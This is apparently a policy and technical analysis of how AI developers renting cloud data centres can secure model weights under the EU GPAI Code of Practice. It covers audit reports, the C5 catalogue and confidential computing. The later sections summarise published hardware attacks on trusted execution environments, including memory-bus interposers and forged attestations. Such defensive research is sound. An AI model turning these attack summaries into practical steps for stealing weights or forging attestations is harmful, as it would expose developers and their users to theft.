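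Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests both companies. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that the description must show which controls belong to which company, and that the auditor's opinion covers both. This is much better evidence, but the supplier has to let its customer's auditor in. Schellman lists data centre hosts as an example of a subservice organisation and suggests the carve-out method when a supplier may not cooperate fully. A large cloud operator has thousands of customers and little reason to let each one's auditor into its buildings.

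Both methods also leave complementary user entity controls untested. These are things that a company with a SOC 2 report says its customers must do for its own controls to work. For example, a cloud operator might say that customers must choose strong passwords, but its auditor does not check whether they do.

### Two clean reports and an open door

These assumptions can leave a gap between two accurate reports. Suppose a model provider rents a locked server room in a cloud operator's data centre, and the door opens only for people on an access list. Somebody has to review the list every few months and remove anyone who no longer needs to enter.

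The operator's auditor checks a sample of the year's entries to the data centre, finds that every person was on the access list, and gives a clean opinion. The operator's report lists review of the names as a complementary user entity control (a control left to the customer), on the reasoning that only the customer knows who still works on its equipment.

The model provider's auditor tests the provider's software, passwords and staff screening. The provider has carved the operator out of this audit, and its report lists "restricting physical access to authorised people" as a control it expects the operator to have. As its monitoring control, the provider has a manager read the operator's report every year. The auditor confirms that the manager read it and gives a clean opinion too.

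Nobody has reviewed the list, so an engineer who left a repair company eight months ago can still open the door, and each entry would look correct in the operator's records. Neither auditor made a mistake, since one tested whether the door opened only for people on the list and the other had no reason to look at the door. If the model provider now sends both reports to the AI Office as proof that it controls physical access, that claim will be false even though the reports are sound.

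The manager could have prevented this by comparing the two reports line by line. Schellman recommends asking whether the supplier's auditor noted any exceptions that affect the company's service, whether the supplier's report lists any customer controls, and whether the company is performing them. A model provider should also start from the Code. For each measure in Appendix 4, it could record who tested it, in which building and when. The record would then show no tester for the access list.

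The AICPA's cybersecurity risk management examination fits Article 55 better. Management is responsible for all the controls in its security programme, including those a third party performs, and must address them all in its description of the programme, so a company can't carve out its cloud operator. The auditor would still need the operator's cooperation to test anything in the data centre, but the model provider would at least see a refusal as missing evidence.

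### What Germany's C5 catalogue adds

C5 is a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, written by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Independent auditors assess cloud operators against it. Microsoft's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalog (C5)* notes that operators can combine the audit with a SOC 2 audit and reuse some of the results.

C5 mainly adds information about the operator's legal and geographical situation, which the SOC 2 criteria do not demand in the same way. Microsoft explains that an audited operator must disclose its jurisdiction, where it processes data, its other certifications and its obligations to disclose information to public authorities. This is partly to help customers judge the threat of industrial espionage. The contents page of the first edition, BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, already listed backup locations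 and the authorities' investigatory powers. According to Coalfire's *C5:2025 Community Draft*, the 2020 edition also covered how operators handle requests from government agencies.

A model provider can check its own register of copies against the list of locations, especially to find backups it didn't know about. It can also learn from the legal disclosures whether a foreign authority could order the operator to hand over data, which inspecting the building would not reveal.

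The newest edition covers the technology in more detail. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) lists 168 criteria in 17 domains, including new ones on supply-chain transparency, confidential computing and keeping clients separate, all of which are relevant to rented clusters. The new criteria become compulsory only for audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* notes that operators may adopt them earlier, so a tenant should ask which edition the auditor used.

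C5 still has the basic limits of an audit report. In *C5 introduction*, the BSI describes it as a baseline for cloud services and expects customers to evaluate the reports in their own risk analysis. It is not a standard for protecting model weights against the attackers in a Security Goal. Some of the most important sites may also have no C5 report. C5 is a legal prerequisite for many service providers, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, so operators with German customers have a strong reason to pay for the audit. A company that rents an American data centre to a few AI developers has much less reason.

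### What the AI Office should receive

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, signatories must state in their Model Reports how far their security measures match international standards or other guidance. Samwald and colleagues give RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of such guidance. RAND, an American research organisation, grades security by the kinds of attackers it should withstand. A SOC 2 report has no such grades, so the model provider has to show how the tested controls relate to attackers. If it claims that a rented building would stop a professional criminal group, it should explain which of those controls would stop the group and where.

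Measure 7.4 calls for signatories to attach any available reports from independent security reviews under Appendix 4.5. It is unclear whether this includes a cloud operator's SOC 2 report, because the appendix is about checking the signatory's own security measures. The sensible reading is that the SOC 2 report is included whenever the signatory counts the operator's guards and locks among those measures.

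The model provider may still need permission to pass the report on. The Digital Realty report allows use by regulators who understand the service and the limits of such audits, so the AI Office could probably use it. But its cover prohibits distribution without written consent. Without that consent, the Code's confidentiality exception would let a model provider leave the report out.

The model provider must give the AI Office its own Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It therefore has to describe security at the rented site even when it can't attach the evidence. In that case, the AI Office would be reading the provider's summary of an auditor's summary and would have good reason to ask for the original.

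Audit reports also go out of date before new ones arrive. Signatories must generally update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, while a SOC 2 report often covers a full year, so two successive updates may rely on the same tests. Signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. For a tenant, these should include a new landlord, a move to another building, and an audit report that is late or no longer clean.

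### Which checks a tenant can carry out alone

Appendix 4.5 lists seven ways to check that security works. The table shows what a model provider renting a cluster can do without the cloud operator's help.

| Check in Appendix 4.5 | What the model provider can do alone | What needs the cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent security reviews | Review its own software, accounts and cloud settings | Review the virtualisation layer, hardware and building |
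| Red-teaming of network and physical access | Attack its own systems and offices | Attack the data centre |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Cover the public services it runs | Cover the operator's services |
| Integrity tests of personnel | Test its own staff | Test technicians and guards |
| Secure channel for reporting security problems | Set up and run the whole channel | Tell site staff that it exists |
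| Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Monitor its virtual machines | Monitor everything beneath them |
| Security team that responds to alerts | Respond on its own systems | Get alerts and act on the other layers |

Only the reporting channel is almost entirely under the tenant's control. It costs little and might work surprisingly well, because a technician who sees something wrong may be reluctant to report a colleague to their shared employer. The contract should make clear that site staff are free to use it.

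Integrity tests, in which an actor might offer an engineer money for access, are probably the hardest to extend to the data centre. A model provider can test its own engineers this way, but few cloud operators would let a customer try to bribe their technicians. The model provider could ask whether the operator runs such tests itself and how often people fail.

The wording on independent reviews fits rented machines poorly. The objective is outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", but OpenAI and Anthropic may have all the expertise they need and still be unable to enter the server room. It would be a mistake for a signatory with a strong security team to read the clause literally and skip outside reviews of a rented site, because an independent auditor may be the only outsider the operator admits.

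When a cloud operator runs the model service, the model provider can still test its own staff and offices, but most of its evidence about the copy on sale has to come from the operator.

### What model providers have published

A signatory doesn't have to set out its hosting arrangements in its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks. Samwald and colleagues require the framework to include only "a high-level description" of the signatory's processes and measures. The same applies to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched excerpts from leading companies' public documents to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. This comparison is useful for finding promises, but they are still the companies' own statements. Policies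 also change quickly, and Anthropic completely rewrote its own in February 2026.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This is close to what Article 55 requires of a tenant, since the same standard applied regardless of who hosted the model. But the policy required only that the company document its explanation, and outsiders could not check a document that stayed inside the company.

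The same version also narrowed the security standard in ASL-3, Anthropic's set of safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it amended a footnote "to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 Security Standard. Before May 2025, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

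For rented machines, the exclusion's scope depends on whether "insider" includes the cloud operator's most skilled administrators. If it does, the standard was not designed to stop them from stealing the weights. If it means only Anthropic's own people, the exclusion does not apply to those administrators. The Code's Security Goal has to cover insiders in either case, so a signatory can't rely on a footnote like this one to leave them out.

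The question still applies after the rewrite, because in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. Under the policy's governance chapter, a senior official reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy, so a deal to put Claude on another company's cloud should get a review. Anthropic also commissions an outside check roughly once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The outside reviewer could therefore confirm that the official had looked at a hosting contract without asking whether the data centre was secure.

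Anthropic set out some more concrete plans in October 2024, saying it would audit its cloud environments regularly, sweep its "physical premises for intruders" and carry out physical red-teaming. It called these plans non-binding and did not mention rented data centres. The cloud audits were meant to catch misconfiguration, which suggests they would check Anthropic's own settings more than the operator's staff or buildings.

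Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, are a more natural place for information about how it checks its rented sites. One of the reports it published in 2026 has an appendix on model weight security, but the appendix takes up only about two of the report's more than one hundred pages. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a public Risk Report to comply with "contractual obligations with third parties", and a confidential hosting agreement could easily contain such obligations. The policy also leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents. Any full account of the checks is therefore more likely to be in Anthropic's Model Reports to the AI Office than in any public document.

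## How confidential computing is meant to shut out the machine's operator

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a cloud operator's staff from reading a model's weights, by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that the operator cannot read. A contract can forbid staff to read the weights, and an audit can give the model provider some reason to believe that they obey, but neither takes away their ability to do it. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, this protection should keep the weights from anyone with privileged access to the host machine, storage, network or data centre, including support staff. The model provider still has to trust the chipmaker.

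### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the machine has to decrypt them before it can answer a request. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Whoever controls the layers beneath the tenant's software could therefore copy the weights out of memory while the model is running.

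In a separate measure for weights in use, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments" (Appendix 4.2, point 5). A trusted execution environment is the protected area, and "attested" means that the hardware can prove to someone elsewhere what is running inside that environment. Even a true promise from a cloud operator that its staff cannot log in would not satisfy this wording by itself.

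A signatory's discretion under the words "as appropriate" depends largely on what confidential computing costs and whether it works at the necessary scale. Both differ between serving a model and training one.

### Loading a model onto a rented machine

Most of the arithmetic in AI happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's have supported confidential computing since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. They need a processor from Intel or AMD that can run a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, applied to Nvidia's chips, loading a model works like this:

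1. The model provider encrypts the weights and uploads them to the operator's storage. The decryption key stays in a key service, a separate system that releases keys only on set conditions.
2. The rented machine starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor measures the software as it loads, which means computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each GPU measures its own firmware.
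3. The virtual machine and each GPU agree on secret keys to encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The processor and the GPUs sign their measurements. These signed statements are the attestation.
5. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers' root keys and that the fingerprints are the expected ones.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this protected area can open it, and sends it over.
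7. Software inside the protected area decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

The operator's staff handle the files throughout, but they see only encrypted data.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the GPU's part of this check on an H100. Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into every GPU during manufacturing. That key certifies a second key, which signs the measurements, and a chain of five certificates connects them to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also checks with Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, then compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the request for a report contains a fresh random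 number, so a dishonest operator cannot answer with an old report from a healthy machine.

An impostor machine could run exactly the right software and still fail attestation, because it has no genuine key to sign with. Nvidia's reference values cover only Nvidia's own firmware and driver, so the model provider has to supply the expected fingerprint of the software that handles the weights.

### Who holds the key and who writes the software

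The most convenient place to store the key is the cloud operator's key service, which may already be able to check attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that storing it there weakens the protection. In their example, an attacker takes over the model provider's administrator account at AWS, edits the rules for the key and decrypts the weights without accessing the protected area. A dishonest or compromised operator poses a similar danger.

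The model provider can instead run the key service on its own machines. It must then build a secure service and check attestations correctly, both of which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. Their remaining option is to put the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. They read RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed attackers, as effectively requiring this option. A signatory whose Security Goal covers attackers only up to criminal groups could probably justify running the key service on its own premises.

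Running the key service also gives a tenant its own record of which machines received the key to the weights. Each server needs the key before it can load the model, so the tenant can check the log of key releases without relying on the operator's records. If the tenant stops trusting a site, it can refuse further releases, although models already running there would continue until someone shut them down. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's hardware destroys its temporary memory keys when the virtual machine closes, which makes it easier to leave a rented site cleanly.

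None of this helps if the software inside the protected area sends the weights out. Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to read the program and decide whether it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the model provider and the cloud operator to be able to inspect the source code. Ideally, each could also build the program independently and get an identical result, so that neither could secretly add anything to the finished version.

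In a rented cluster, the model provider writes most of this software and knows what fingerprint to expect, but in a cloud-run model service, the operator may write it. An attestation from Bedrock would then show Anthropic that AWS's program was running, which is useful only if Anthropic has reviewed that program and can withhold the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* recommends that the model provider verify the environment before releasing the key.

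Schambach and colleagues' system, EnclaveX, addresses another way the operator can gain access. Many companies manage clusters with Kubernetes, a program that distributes work among machines. A Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and inspect it as a privileged user. If the administrator works for the cloud operator, the virtual machine fails to keep the operator out. EnclaveX therefore measures the AI application separately, gives the key only to the application and disables the tools for copying its memory.

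### What the hardware encrypts and what it only isolates

The GPU has to do arithmetic with the weights, so they cannot stay encrypted all the time, although descriptions of confidential computing often give the impression that they do. The hardware encrypts the weights in some places, and in others it leaves them readable but blocks access.

| Where the weights are | Hopper GPUs | Blackwell GPUs |
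|---|---|---|
| Memory of the main processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's own memory | Isolated, but readable inside | Apparently the same |
| Links between GPUs in one machine | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Network between machines | Needs separate encryption | Needs separate encryption |

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives. A GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again and puts them in a shared holding area. The GPU then collects and decrypts them. The operator can see only encrypted data in the holding area. The encryption also lets the receiving side detect tampering.

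Once the weights reach the protected part of the GPU's memory, a firewall blocks the host from accessing them. The firewall also restricts access to the H100's control registers, through which a host manages the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this restriction by acting as a hostile host and trying to read about four million register locations. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a usable value. With it on, only 0.02% did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. Nvidia has not publicly documented the purpose of every one of the 1,042 locations that still respond.

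Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory or only isolated there. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted. They measured speed and took the security as given, whereas Gu and colleagues examined the mechanism, so the latter's account of isolation is more reliable, at least for the H100. An H100's memory is hard to tap because it is inside the same sealed package as the processor. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, has external memory chips, and Nvidia does encrypt the traffic between them and the processor.

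The links between GPUs matter because a large model is split among several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. An eight-GPU Hopper machine sends this traffic unencrypted. All eight GPUs belong to one virtual machine, so no other tenant shares the links, but someone who could tap the hardware might read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts these links too.

Confidential computing is also meant to protect data from the management controller, which an operator's technicians can use to reach a server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that in this mode Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every path from the controller to the tenant's data and let it read only basic information about the card's health. This would help even a tenant that rents whole physical machines, as OpenAI does from CoreWeave, because the owner usually keeps control of the controller. Nvidia does not claim that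 this mode stops sophisticated physical attacks.

### One model, eight GPUs and a failed check

Qwen3.5-397B is openly available, so nobody needs to steal it, but its published size makes it a convenient example. Its 397 billion weights take up 397 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each. A Blackwell B200 GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so at least three are needed to hold the weights. In practice a company uses more, because each request in progress also needs memory. Asad and Grunseid ran this model on all eight GPUs of one machine.

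Every GPU in that machine receives part of the model, so the key service should require nine valid attestations, one from each GPU and one from the processor. Suppose seven GPUs pass and the eighth has outdated firmware. Its measurements do not match the reference values, so the key service withholds the key. The machine then holds only encrypted files, so the weights are safe, but the model provider cannot use any of the eight GPUs.

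A technician may have caused the failure by replacing a broken GPU and forgetting to update the new one, so it does not prove that anyone attacked the machine. The provider can ask the operator to fix the problem, or set up the model again on the other seven GPUs, which have ample memory. It would be dangerous to get the machine working again by adding the unknown firmware to the list of accepted versions. A company that is short of chips will be tempted to do that, so whoever can change the list should not also be responsible for keeping the service running.

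Bigger models may not fit in one confidential virtual machine, which on Blackwell can include at most eight GPUs. A model with two trillion weights, stored the same way, would fill at least eleven B200 GPUs, so it would need two virtual machines and an encrypted connection between them. Nvidia's next generation raises the limit. The company's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 processors form a single protected domain.

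### What it costs to serve a model this way

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the most careful public test so far. They used one machine with eight B200 GPUs and compared each workload with confidential computing on and off, keeping the GPUs, disks and model files the same. The table compares their results with those of two other tests. Serving losses are reductions in throughput, the amount of text produced per second.

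| Test | Hardware | Model | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 (Hopper) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.8% loss, falling to 35.0% as more requests ran together |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34% to 39% loss |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Under 1% loss in the main test |
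| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% loss |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% loss |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion | Each step took 11% to 13% longer |

Most of the difference between the Hopper and Blackwell results probably comes from software rather than the newer chip. In the second row, with unmodified software and a similarly small model, Blackwell lost about as much performance as Hopper had.

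Confidential computing can slow a model down because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the processor sends the GPU commands and reads back the result. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer under confidential computing, and reading back the result can force the GPU to wait. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that sent about 181 commands per step. Each step took 2.41 times as long with confidential computing on, but only 1.04 times as long when they bundled the commands into one package. Moving the read-back into the background removed most of the remaining delay.

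Performance still drops somewhat when several GPUs share a model, because they have to encrypt everything they exchange. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads the request, so the drop is greatest for short answers. On eight GPUs, performance fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and by 1% to 4% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Users would notice the difference in a service that mostly returns one-line answers, but hardly at all in one that writes reports or code.

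Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives similar results for Qwen3.5-397B on the newer B300. Nvidia claims 98% of normal performance in the headline, but only two of the fourteen settings in the results did that well. The losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged just under 4%. Nvidia and Confidential.ai both have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but their results are close, and Asad and Grunseid also published the settings in which their product category performed badly.

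The other drawbacks are small or occasional. Confidential computing did not increase power use, and it reserved 0.7 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. Moving data from the processor to a GPU was about fifteen times slower, at 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test. At that speed, loading the 397-gigabyte model onto one GPU after another would take less than two minutes, and a server loads the model only when it starts. Nvidia also disables detailed performance measurements that could reveal what the GPU is doing, so engineers lose some of their tools.

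A signatory would therefore find it hard to argue that cost makes confidential computing inappropriate for serving models on recent Nvidia hardware. It could reasonably ask for time to adapt its software, or point to older machines it cannot replace yet.

### Training is a different problem

In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, the whole slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Training needs far more of that traffic than serving does, and better software cannot remove it. The slowdown also depends on the number format. When they trained the 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers, a common way to save time, encryption made each step take 24% longer.

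Percentages like these are expensive at the scale of a leading developer. Losing a tenth of the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, for example, would waste about $125 million a month. It would also delay Anthropic's models, which may matter more to the company than the money.

A bigger difficulty is that all these tests used a single machine. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs in groups of eight has 1,250 machines, which have to exchange results throughout the training run. Normally a network card moves data directly to and from GPU memory. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor at each end, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Inside one machine, four GPUs combined their results at 156 gigabytes per second with encryption on. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between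 machines, but the difference in speed suggests that the slowdown across a large cluster could be much worse than 13%.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, should let network cards and GPUs join the protected area directly and restore the shortcut. Asad and Grunseid's machine did not yet support it. Even Vera Rubin's 72-GPU domain would be a tiny part of a training cluster the size of SpaceX's Colossus 1. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated confidential training across thousands of chips.

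A signatory can therefore reasonably rely on "as appropriate" to leave confidential computing out of its largest training runs for now. This is awkward because the training cluster holds the newest and most capable weights, which a spy would want most. The Code's measure is easier to follow for models already on sale. A signatory that omits it from training should have to show the AI Office what else stops the operator's staff from reading memory, such as a site with no other tenants and its own guards at the racks. It could also use confidential computing for smaller jobs around the main run, such as testing a finished checkpoint.

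### Who uses it

The basic technology is easy to rent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list confidential computing products from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* adds the Chinese company Tencent to the clouds that offer confidential virtual machines. VentureBeat cites research in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technique, co-sponsored the research. The figure covers organisations in general, so it does not show how many model providers protect their weights this way.

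Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, is a clearer case. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that its Model Vault Encrypted product runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses an Intel service to check the attestations. Cohere's *Security Model* states the goal of preventing everyone except the customer, including the infrastructure provider and Cohere itself, from reading the customer's prompts and answers. The same hardware should also hide the weights from the infrastructure provider while the model runs, but Cohere does not present that as the purpose. AWS presents Bedrock's protections in much the same way. Companies advertise privacy because customers pay for it, while protection of the weights is a side effect that none of them has promised.

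Anthropic has published more about protecting weights than most model providers. Its paper with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, covers giving a model to a cloud operator that cannot read it. But the paper sets out design principles and does not say that Claude runs this way. It also leaves out training and the links between GPUs. A year later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked implementing confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities, which suggests that much of the work remained.

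Custom chips are a further obstacle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Nvidia's H100 as an example of an AI chip with confidential computing built in. For chips without it, they describe two options: attaching the chip to a protected area on the main processor, or treating the entire virtual machine as the protected area. The weights then travel to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is "not airtight". The attested machines with AI chips that AWS has offered since 2025 seem closest to the second option. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's, so it would have to establish for each type what the hardware encrypts and isolates, and who can check this.

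## What confidential computing does not guarantee

A cloud operator that offers confidential computing can tell a model provider that it "cannot see" the weights. That claim is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. The chip is genuine.
2. The chip's signing keys are secret.
3. The software that the chip measures is sound.
4. Nobody tampers with the hardware.
5. Whoever checks the attestation is independent of the operator.

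Published research gives a model provider some reason to doubt every assumption behind confidential computing. Physical tampering is the biggest worry, because the operator owns the hardware and chooses who may open it.

### Genuine chips and secret keys

A model provider never sees the chips it rents and relies on their signed attestations to confirm they are genuine. Anyone who steals a signing key can forge an attestation on an unprotected machine, and the provider's key service may then send that machine the decryption key for the model's weights.

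AMD's processors derive a different signing key for each version of their firmware, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware should be unable to imitate a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP (AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines). Using only software, they extracted the root secret from which all the keys are derived, which let them forge an attestation for any firmware version. The attack assumes control of the host machine and its firmware, which a cloud operator has.

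AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act, since the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This is weak reassurance, because customers could use attestation after the older flaw to check that a machine was running repaired firmware, and Shen and Qin can now fake that check. They demonstrated the attack only on EPYC Milan, however, so a model provider can avoid it by never releasing weights to those processors.

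### Software that only Nvidia can inspect

A model provider can read its own code before trusting it with the weights, but much of Nvidia's software is either built into the GPU or released without source code.

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the undocumented parts of the H100 from experiments and Nvidia's patents. They examined six routes that carry data and commands between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts control commands but leaves information about their order readable. A hostile host could follow the activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of a large transfer can also reveal its size. When the GPU erases memory that a program has finished with, it sends an unprotected completion signal, which the host could alter.

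The researchers reported all of these weaknesses to Nvidia, and none gave them access to any weights. The parts of the system they could not check matter more. Weights reach the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Because key parts of CUDA are closed, Gu and colleagues listed its confidentiality and resistance to tampering as unknown, and could only reason about what Nvidia ought to be doing. A large model also needs several GPUs, but they tested only one because their machine did not support several in confidential mode. A model provider that tells the AI Office its weights are safe on this route is therefore relying partly on Nvidia's assurances.

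Attestation can also miss code run by a malicious host. Shen and Qin describe work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables of hardware information that the host supplies when a confidential virtual machine starts. Attestation does not cover these tables, so a malicious host could use them to run its own code inside the protected area while the model provider still receives the fingerprint it expected.

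Fabricked, a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP, exploited flaws in AMD's own design. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud host could use the motherboard's firmware to read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation without touching the hardware. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted in its published threat model, which means SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand attacks that use it. Shen and Qin note that AMD has since issued updates. A model provider can refuse machines that lack them, but only while the signing keys are secret, because a host that had the keys could report a false firmware version.

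Side channels are harder to repair. These are leaks from the way a program behaves, such as which parts of memory it uses and when. The TDXRay toolkit lets a host trace the memory use of confidential virtual machines on Intel processors, and SNPeek does similar work on AMD's. AMD classes both sets of techniques as already known and outside its threat model, though its Zen 5 processors have features against some of them. It advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. A side channel is unlikely to reveal hundreds of billions of weights, but researchers have previously used such leaks to recover cryptographic keys, and a thief who already has the encrypted model file needs only the key.

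### Tampering when the owner is the suspect

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that each used a small device fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, which gives an attacker a pattern to work with. Intel's earlier PC chips varied the result each time. But that design supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, far too little for a large model, and Intel wanted to support a terabyte.

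Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys from servers that use Intel's SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Battering RAM attack worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. Its device cost less than 50 euros and required only limited access to the motherboard, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that did most of the work. Both attacks apply to DDR4, an older type of memory, so they matter less for new AI servers.

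In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the threat to DDR5, the newer type of memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them forge attestations for both SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. A forum review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and adds that a forged attestation with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

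The attack also undermined Nvidia's protection, although the researchers did not break into a GPU. With a forged Intel attestation, they could present the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, and run AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's check. A model provider that trusted such a machine would hand over the key to its weights, and the sealed package around an H100's memory would not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results may not apply to Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines, which use processors Nvidia designed itself.

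The table sets these three attacks beside the two from 2026 that need no physical access.

| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Maker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Physical | Up to about $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under €50 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
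| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers; Nvidia's attestation indirectly | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the motherboard's firmware | No special hardware | AMD issued updates |
| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | No special hardware | AMD saw no need to act |

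Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected DDR5 platforms as the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon server processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and applies it to Battering RAM's method in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD makes exceptions when a fix is practical. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also requires physical access. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips through an update, so the weakness behind TEE.fail cannot be fixed on them. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026.

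Nvidia's threat model is wider than Intel's or AMD's in one respect. Gu and colleagues explain that it covers an operator who intercepts traffic between the processor and the GPU, or removes a GPU and reattaches it. It excludes sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic between GPUs in one of the modes that leave it unencrypted. The reply adds that an attacker may struggle to get the equipment needed to decode the traffic. There is good reason not to rely on that difficulty for long, because the price of memory attacks has fallen from $170,000 to under $1,000.

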